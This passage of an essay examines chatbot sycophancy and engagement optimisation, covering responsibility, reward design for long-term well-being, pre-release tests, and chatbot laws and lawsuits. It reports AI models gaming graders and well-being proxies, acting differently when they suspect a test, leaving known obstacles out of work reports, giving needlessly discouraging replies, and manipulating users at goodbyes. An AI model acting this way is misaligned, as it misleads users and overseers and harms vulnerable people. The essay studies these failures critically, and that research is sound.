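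Workers whom a company replaces have a different complaint, because they aren't the customers and get no product in return. The Vatican's note grants that AI can increase expertise, create jobs and free people from dull tasks, but says that current approaches can also deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and make them keep pace with machines. It describes work as "not only a means of earning one's daily bread" but also a source of personal growth, healthy relationships and a sense of shared responsibility. Human lives have value whatever they produce, so it is a mistake to treat people as a cost to cut for efficiency. The note concludes that AI should assist human judgement, and that society shouldn't aim to replace more and more human work.

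Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of workers in the industrial age.

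People who don't share the Church's beliefs can also value work for more than pay. In 2016 the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog listed four other goods that people can get from it: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. Adults spend so much time at work that many would struggle to find these goods elsewhere. A firm that judges a customer-service bot by the wages it saves doesn't count any of them.

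But much work offers few of these goods. Someone who reads scripts to angry callers against a timer may achieve little excellence and get little recognition. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher argues that paid work is bad for many people and that we should welcome escaping it, provided that we can share the gains and find better things to do. Few people think that lamplighters had a right to keep lighting gas lamps forever. Automation can also help people who are poorer than the workers it replaces, for instance by making legal advice affordable.

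These replies refute the claim that firms have a general duty not to replace workers. They leave a more modest duty to consider what workers lose beyond their wages, and perhaps to share the savings with them. They also do little to defend a firm that keeps its staff but takes the judgement out of their jobs. Danaher's case for automation depends on people being free to do something better, but these workers still work all day, with less opportunity to use or improve their skills.

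### Who is responsible when harm follows from a metric

Users disagree about whom to blame for flattery. In the Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues studied, some described it as a by-product of training, others as a deliberate business decision, and others as the fault of users themselves. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word "sycophant" because it has always implied a motive, both in ancient Athens, where it meant a malicious accuser, and in its modern sense of a flatterer. A language model has no such motive, so calling it a sycophant misplaces the blame.

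Aristotle called a person who tries to please everyone for no further purpose obsequious, and a person who does it for money or what money can buy a flatterer. A chatbot resembles the obsequious person at most. If anyone is a flatterer in this sense, it is a company that knows its product flatters people and keeps it that way because that makes money.

Bertina and Shakeri see a deeper problem, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a system learns its behaviour and its makers can't predict what it will do, there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible for the result. Responsibility for a chatbot's bad advice seems to be spread among designers, providers, regulators and the user.

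Such a gap may exist for real surprises. Meta's researchers could hardly have predicted that rewarding a model for hearts would teach it to repeat "Bye! Sending Love!" But people are responsible for more than they intend or predict in detail. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message didn't mean to hurt anyone or know the cyclist was there, but she knew that reading at the wheel was dangerous. By April 2025, researchers had been warning about flattery for several years. People at OpenAI also chose the reward signals, set their weights and approved the release, so there were many human decisions to examine.

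Intent still affects how much blame a company deserves. A company that sets out to make lonely people dependent acts worse than one that fails to check for dependence, even if users end up equally dependent. But intent matters much less to whether the company must put things right. Once it learns that its chatbot is encouraging someone's delusions, it has the same reason to act whether or not it intended the behaviour.

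*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to an AI system on the basis of its designer's intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects aren't really evidence of intention, since people can foresee a result without wanting it. But they are a good basis for responsibility, because before a company trains anything, it can consider the easiest ways for a system to raise the metric it has chosen. A system could lengthen conversations by making goodbyes difficult, get more thumbs-up clicks by agreeing with people, or raise the share of callers who never reach a person by hiding the option to speak to one. A company that adopts a metric without considering these possibilities is negligent, and one that considers them and goes ahead without safeguards is reckless.

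Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. People can learn to watch for a swindler, but they have no obvious warning signs when an effect builds up gradually in a relationship that seems happy. The company can also miss the effect if only a few users are affected, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. But a company that could have checked has little excuse for not knowing, especially since it is usually the only one with the records.

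Users bear some responsibility too, for example if they send a cruel message that a chatbot drafted. Their share is smaller when flattery has weakened the judgement they needed to see the problem. Within the company, responsibility is harder to divide, because one person picks the metric, another adjusts the weights and a third approves the launch. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Some of them can still be more to blame than others. An employee who warned that a model seemed too agreeable has done at least part of their duty, and a manager who heard the warning and could have delayed the release is more to blame.

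## Training and designing for users' long-term interests

A company can address a model's excessive agreeableness by changing what training rewards, delaying the model's release, or later changing the app around it. Changes to training affect every conversation but are hard to get right. Changes to the app are quick and cheap but leave the model's underlying behavior the same.

### Rewarding what happens later

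Most people rate an answer within seconds, before anyone knows whether it helped. *RLHS* (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested delaying the rating, using a chatbot that advised shoppers on questions such as whether a television had a certain feature. When the researchers trained it on ratings given straight after the conversation, it learned to give misleadingly hopeful answers, which shoppers liked until they found out what they had bought. The researchers then showed raters a simulated result of the purchase before asking for a rating. In a study with real people, the chatbot trained on these later ratings was better at helping them get what they wanted, and they were more satisfied with it.

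A shopper learns the outcome quickly, but it may take a year to learn whether advice about a marriage was good or bad. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest ways to extend the idea to personal advice. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Replying "They're probably just busy" once does no harm, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. That harm would not show up in ratings of single replies.

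The proposed method that needs the fewest resources is to reward features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. The one that needs the most is to compare whole conversations once their outcomes are known and favour those that led to less regret. As an intermediate option, a company could train a "value model" to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it, and use those predictions to reward individual replies.

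Bad predictions need not mislead the chatbot if the company uses a method called potential-based reward shaping. After each reply, the chatbot earns the rise or fall in the predicted outcome. After a follow-up weeks later, it earns the difference between the actual outcome and the last prediction. For a conversation with two replies, where Φ₀, Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the successive predictions and R is the actual outcome, the total is:

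(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (R − Φ₂) = R − Φ₀

Suppose the value model predicts a final clarity score of 0.40 for the user. The prediction rises to 0.50 after a frank reply and falls to 0.45 after a comforting evasion, and the user scores 0.70 at the follow-up. The rewards are the successive changes, +0.10, −0.05 and +0.25, which add up to 0.30. Because the later predictions cancel out, the chatbot gains nothing overall by making a conversation look promising. But if the company skips the follow-up to save money, the total depends on the last prediction, and the chatbot can learn to exploit the value model's errors. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that shaping only helps to work out which replies deserve credit, so someone still has to decide what a good outcome is.

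### Who defines well-being, and how a model could game it

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on and which role the chatbot plays: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues argue for this mode but present no experimental results.

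The paper defines well-being as how far a conversation supports someone's life over time, not only their mood. It suggests measuring this with established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and with measures suited to the user's decision, such as regret or progress towards a goal. These measures can conflict. For example, a woman who leaves a secure job to paint might be more satisfied with her life but much further from buying a house. She can choose how bluntly the chatbot talks to her, but the company that trains it decides how much each outcome counts.

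Letting users choose the mode answers much of the paternalism objection, but the people who need the mode most may not use it. Someone developing a delusion can switch back to a chatbot that agrees with them. Anderson and colleagues propose that the mode detect patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence, then point out the pattern or slow the conversation down. The company would have to scan intimate conversations to do this, which some users would dislike more than the flattery.

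The paper warns that models learn to exploit substitutes for well-being, such as engagement, when trained on them, but its own measures, which include regret, progress and clarity, are substitutes too. Regret may be the easiest to exploit. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people feel more in the right, which leaves them with less to regret. A model could also increase reported progress by steering people towards easier goals, or reported clarity by making them certain of something false.

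Missing survey answers can also raise the average well-being score without making users better off. Suppose 100 people use the mode, and 60 end up with a score of 8 out of 10 and 40 with a score of 3. The true average is 6. If 30 of the unhappy users ignore the follow-up survey, the average among those who answer is about 7.3. A company that trained a chatbot on these answers would be rewarding it for driving unhappy people away.

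When training rewards single replies, a model can earn those rewards with simpler tricks, such as ending every answer with a stock sentence about the other person's feelings. OpenAI has met a similar problem with HealthBench, its test of medical answers. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking scheme and can score higher without being more useful, so the company adjusts scores for length. More capable models may be better at such tricks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward.

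A company could make gaming easier to detect by keeping some measures out of training. For example, it might train the model to reduce the regret users report, then assign the mode to a random group of users and check whether they slept better or saw more of their friends. The check would include users who had since stopped using the app. If reported regret fell but the other measures didn't change, the model would probably have learned to influence the survey answers. With these checks, the proposal is worth trying, since companies already train on approval, which has the same weaknesses and measures something less important.

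### Tests that could stop a release

After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests looked good. It later developed a test for emotional reliance, in which an AI grader checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's rules about unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the new version followed the rules in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50%. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), unsatisfactory replies to people in distress fell by 65–80%. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI confirmed that the test was now a standard part of its pre-release safety review.

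Such tests are deliberately hard. OpenAI says they often use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so the scores don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use. OpenAI measures that separately, from live conversations. In its newer tests, another AI plays a difficult user and adapts to the chatbot's replies. OpenAI scores these tests by the share of replies that follow its policies, which can make a model look safer than a heavy user would find it. If 99% of a model's replies followed the policies and its errors were independent, it would still break them at least once in about 40% of conversations with 50 replies.

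The tests also can't show whether anyone becomes dependent, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation. They measure whether the chatbot follows the company's policy, so a company with a lax policy could get excellent scores.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original conversations that OpenAI used to build the simulation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the same happens in conversations about loneliness, which may seem less artificial to a model than simulated coding tasks.

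Testing a model before release protects users only if a bad result can delay the release. OpenAI already uses tests this way for other risks. Before it let staff use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, it introduced alignment tests that could block the model. It could also set a minimum passing score on tests for sycophancy and user dependence, and publish that score before anyone knows how the next model performs.

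### Reminders, referrals and friction

OpenAI has added gentle reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. They cost the company little, and users can easily dismiss them. Slightly stronger friction seems to work, at least for people who already want to cut down. In 2023 David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen studied 280 people who had chosen to install one sec, an app that makes users pause for a breath before opening a distracting app and then offers to close it. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open distracting apps, and after six weeks they tried to open them 37% less often than in the first week.

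Interfaces that slow people down can also reduce overreliance on AI. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves first. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI explained its suggestions. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings would probably have dropped those designs.

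Developers can limit the feelings that a chatbot claims to have. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users who appear to be under 18 or to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. For users of all ages, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships. Adults would probably lose little from such limits, since the colder chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were less likeable but about as helpful.

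ChatGPT also refers people in distress to friends, relatives, professionals and crisis lines, but the rest of the conversation can undermine a referral. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who was talking to it about suicide, but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April 2025. This supports the argument by Anderson and colleagues that a better interface isn't enough if the underlying model is still optimized to please users. OpenAI has since begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models, which changes which model responds as well as what appears on the screen.

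### What it cost to make ChatGPT less flattering

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, partly to correct the flattery of GPT-4o. The company reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and tailoring its advice to them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on emotional dependence found that GPT-5 still struggled with users who felt addicted to chatbots.

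After many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers. Within about a week it also made GPT-5 warmer, with small remarks such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. In mid-October Sam Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". By then, customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

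That same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees told the newspaper he said that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The memo doesn't show that OpenAI brought the flattery back. The company could have reached its goal by making ChatGPT faster or better at finding information. Warmth also doesn't require flattery, since a friendly reply can still tell someone they were wrong, although the warmth training tested by Ibrahim and colleagues increased both. The episode does show that users noticed the coldness immediately and complained, while the benefits went mostly to people who never knew they had avoided a crisis. A company that listens to its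 customers will therefore hear far more about the drawbacks of such a correction than about its benefits.

### What companies promise and how they earn money

OpenAI's statement that it doesn't aim for time spent is consistent with the memo, in which the company measured how many people open ChatGPT each day, not how long they stay. The statement therefore doesn't cover the number of daily users, which the company was trying to increase.

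In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on faithfulness to human intent, together with harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The models should serve what people value, and people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that. When a user keeps asking to hear that a bad plan is brilliant, the instruction may conflict with the user's values, and the model has to judge which to follow. This discretion allows the model to be honest, but it also allows it to decide that the user values praise.

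Advertising makes it harder for a company to keep a promise not to optimise for the time users spend. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent. That second commitment now conflicts with a source of income, which it didn't when the company relied on subscriptions.

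Anthropic announced the following month that Claude would remain free of advertising, arguing that ads would give it a reason to prolong conversations. In its published constitution for Claude, from January 2026, the company tells the model not to flatter people and to encourage only reliance that they would endorse on reflection. The standard for reliance is close to Frankfurt's test and has the same weakness. Anthropic also has a financial interest in heavier use, because it charges many business customers by the amount of text its models process. Anderson and colleagues include such pricing among the incentives that favour short-term satisfaction.

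Companion apps may have the widest gap between what developers promise and what their products do. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, argued in a 2024 TED talk that developers should optimise AI companions for human flourishing instead of engagement. Yet in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika often responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation. The company may not have intended those replies, but it could have found them as easily as the researchers did.

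Anderson and colleagues want any company that sells a well-being mode to say what it optimises each mode for, and to repeat the same tests after every major update. Outsiders could then check whether the product does what the company says. This would have been useful with ChatGPT, whose manner changed several times in 2025 under the same name.

### Current models and the risk of overcorrection

Developers mostly compare a new model with its predecessor. The table lists the results most relevant to flattery and dependence that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for recent models.

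| Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sycophancy "markedly improved", discouraging replies slightly more common |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Earlier Claude models | Similar on user well-being, with some worse replies about suicide and self-harm |
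| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | Mixed on safety tests that included user well-being |

The table can't be used to rank the companies, because each used its own tests. It also doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The results still suggest that progress is uneven. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were worse than earlier models in some ways when discussing suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with this by changing the instructions that Claude receives on its website. Anthropic says the safety instructions also improved the results for Mythos 5.1 there. Businesses that build their own products on these models may not use the same instructions.

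Shared tests would make comparison easier. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that anyone can run, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday problems such as a difficult relationship, whereas most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. HumaneBench, released by Building Humane Technology in November 2025, tested 15 models, most of which companies have since replaced. The models scored higher when instructed to put well-being first, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when instructed to disregard it. A company that builds a companion app on such a model can therefore undo much of the developer's work by adding a one-sentence instruction.

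Developers can also overcorrect for flattery. Anthropic uses the term "wet blanket" for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, and these became slightly more common in Sonnet 5 as sycophancy fell. An earlier group of models showed the same trade-off. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic described a test of whether its models would change course when given real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had deliberately reduced this tendency in Opus.

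A model that disagrees needlessly is inaccurate as well as impolite. Suppose model A corrects 60% of users' false claims and accepts 98% of their true ones, while model B corrects 90% of the false claims but accepts only 75% of the true ones. If users make 1,000 claims and 800 are true, A responds wrongly to 96 of them (80 false claims it accepts and 16 true ones it disputes), and B responds wrongly to 220 (20 false and 200 true). B would still score higher on a sycophancy test that included only false claims.

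## What laws and courts require of designers

Laws can bind every company, whereas a company can undo a voluntary safeguard in its next update and its competitors may never adopt one. Congress has done little to regulate AI, so most American rules on chatbot design come from the states. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of 12 states. Those of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

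The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This can include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or a business's own operations, so it does not address the skills and human contact that people lose when a firm replaces its staff with them.

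### Telling users that they are talking to AI

All 12 state laws require providers to tell users they are talking to AI. In California, a company must do so if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Washington's law will also require providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. In the European Union, the AI Act has required a notice since August 2026 unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI.

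These rules prevent a real deception but are a weak remedy for flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label did little to reduce flattery's influence. A notice that the chatbot tends to take the user's side might help more.

### Crisis procedures

The 12 laws also require companies to detect messages about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for doing this. California requires companies to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise through better detection, more users or more distress.

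Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT showed that referring a user to crisis services may not be enough. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis contacts, Oregon's law will require companies to take further steps based on clinical practice.

California named its newest chatbot law after Raine. The state senate passed it 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. A company that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis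 line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

### Children and engagement techniques

SB 243 requires companies to remind users every three hours to take a break if they know those users are minors. An earlier draft would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines compelling, according to a committee analysis by the California Legislature. Lawmakers dropped that restriction from the final version. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. If that figure is typical, the reminder will reach few teenagers, though a small group may talk for hours.

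In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned offering children a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms (California Legislature, 2025). Adam's Law, a less strict measure he signed on 10 September 2026, instead requires companies to take specific precautions. From July 2027, they must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

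Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it has emotions, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or offering "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes the duties towards minors in SB 243, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and Adam's Law sets no later date for the deletion, but most of its own duties start only in July 2027.

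New York went further on 28 October 2026 with the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including flattery or sycophancy, emotional appeals, outputs framed as the chatbot's own opinions, and suggestions that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. It also bans outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

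Neither state defines flattery. California's wording at least allows a tutoring chatbot to tell a struggling pupil "well done", because that praise fits the context. New York's has no such qualification, so a cautious company might remove encouragement altogether. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

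A narrow reading would cause the opposite problem, because much of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues found contained little praise. A regulator could test for it by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side in turn. If the chatbot supported whoever was speaking, that would be better evidence of flattery than a count of compliments.

The replies that companion apps gave to goodbyes raise a similar difficulty. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal, so New York's law clearly covers it, and California's law bans discouraging breaks. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is neither an emotional appeal nor an obvious attempt to discourage a break. Yet this tactic kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. The two laws may therefore be clearest about tactics that companies already have a commercial reason to avoid.

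Adam's Law requires independent audits starting by 2029, which could help with such borderline cases. But until 2032 it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and most makers of specialised companion apps probably earn far less than that.

### Rules that also cover adults

Most experiments on flattery and dependence involved adults, but most American limits on engagement techniques protect only children. China's approach is broader. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence. It also required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or dependence. The final measures took effect in July 2026.

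A ban on certain design goals is easy to evade. A company that trains a chatbot to lengthen conversations can truthfully say that it never aimed to make anyone dependent. A duty to look for dependence avoids this problem but needs a threshold, and researchers still disagree about when attachment becomes addiction. A regulator also can't wait for a chatbot to close to see whether its users grieve. California avoids the need for a dependence threshold by regulating the chatbot's behavior.

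The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

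The distortion can be either the aim or the effect of the technique, so regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to hurt anyone, but they still have to prove every other element. A curiosity hook that keeps someone chatting for 80 seconds does no significant harm by itself. If months of flattery persuade someone to stop taking medication, the harm is clear, but the company can reply that it used no purposeful technique and that the flattery was an unintended side effect of training.

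The European Commission plans to deal more directly with addictive design and dark patterns in a Digital Fairness Act. It had scheduled a proposal for late 2026, and the European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text. Companies therefore have no duties under the act yet.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices whatever the consumer's age. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders don't require any change in design, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes such scrutiny as an influence on the bills that Congress and the states considered.

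| Rule | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | People it protects can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force |
| California, Adam's Law | Public prosecutors, with penalties of up to $15,000 per child for each violation; harmed children can also sue | Main duties start 1 July 2027 |
| New York, AI notices and crisis protocol | Attorney general | In force |
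| New York, unsafe features for minors | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| China, human-like AI services | Internet regulator and other agencies | In force since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | National authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, AI notices | National authorities | In force since August 2026 |
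| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet decided | Planned |

### Speech, privacy and access to support

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for a state to restrict speech because of its content, even when the audience is young. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A company could argue that New York's ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" also restricts content. The state could reply that a chatbot has no opinions, and that presenting a product to a child as a friend is a deceptive sales practice. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbot replies.

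Protecting children also affects adults' privacy, because a company can't treat children differently without estimating everyone's age. Adam's Law requires companies either to rely on age information, such as signals from the phone's operating system or app store, or to give every user the children's protections. In New York, companies must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous, and companies must delete the data afterwards, as LaCasse also reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California's crisis rules will require companies to keep, for at least three years, conversations that indicate serious self-harm by a child. These records could help a family prove what happened, but they are among the most intimate a company could hold.

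Restrictions can also cut people off from support. The Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools, including educational ones. According to Lecher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said another California law would cut young people off from essential information. That law requires social media companies to either remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or exclude those users. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, partly because it preserved access to AI tools.

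New York's rule on memory may carry the most serious risk of this kind. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that his father hits him, and on Tuesday asks how to get out of going home. The law bars the chatbot from using personal information from an earlier session and has no exception for safety, so on Tuesday it would have to respond without using what he said on Monday. California's rule makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

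### When a design counts as defective

Most of these rules are new, so people who say a chatbot harmed them have relied mainly on older law. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if every unit works as intended. Courts commonly ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits given the safer designs available. Someone suing over a chatbot that begs users to stay could point to a neutral goodbye as the safer design, since it would cost almost nothing to build and the company would lose only some engagement.

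Companies usually reply that the claim is really about words. A reader can't normally sue a publisher because a novel contains bad ideas, and Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Claimants against social media companies have tried to avoid both defences by challenging features such as endless scrolling and notifications, which work the same way whatever the posts contain.

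This distinction is harder to draw for chatbots, because removing flattery changes what the chatbot says, whereas removing endless scrolling leaves every post unchanged. Section 230 probably protects a chatbot company less, because the company's own model writes the replies. Legal claims about training may be the easiest to separate from speech, since a reward for longer conversations does not depend on their subject. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of a platform's choices about content as protected expression, but left open whether this covers feeds that respond solely to how users behave. A system like Chai's, which picked replies by predicting whether users would keep writing, looks closer to such a feed than to an editor.

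Megan Garcia brought an early test case against Character.AI's owner, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after an intense relationship with one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view, and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

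Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging defective design and failure to warn. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Causation is likely to be hard to prove in such cases, because a suicide usually has several causes and the person who died can't explain which mattered. The rest of the conversation could still have made things worse, even if the chatbot repeatedly told him to seek help.

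Claims about design have succeeded against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about addictive design and awarded a young woman $6 million in total. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. According to Levy, the settlement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. It sets no precedent and doesn't bind other companies, but it gives them a strong financial reason to change similar features.

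### What the states allege

States can also use consumer protection law, which usually lets them challenge an unfair or misleading practice without proving that it caused a particular death. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned leading AI companies in a letter that sycophantic and delusional replies might break state law. They asked for independent audits and for companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. The letter was not binding, but it made it harder for the companies to claim later that they had not known of the problem.

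Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner and founders the following month. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls the app "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product" and alleges that its designers put engagement ahead of children's well-being. It relies partly on the founders' earlier work at Google, which had decided not to release their chatbot, to show that they knew the risks. It quotes one of them, Noam Shazeer, saying in 2023 that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything and that a start-up can move faster. His statement supports the claim that he could foresee some danger, though not necessarily the harms Kentucky alleges.

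In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more filed separate suits on 14 October. They argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI says it has built protections for young people and will keep improving them. The evidence on GPT-4o supports the claim that training on user approval made ChatGPT more agreeable, but suggests this was an unintended side effect. Each state's law will determine whether that matters, since a practice can be unfair without being deliberate.

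### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that children could still use other features, including interactive stories with romantic and violent themes, and could get back to open-ended chats by entering a false date of birth.

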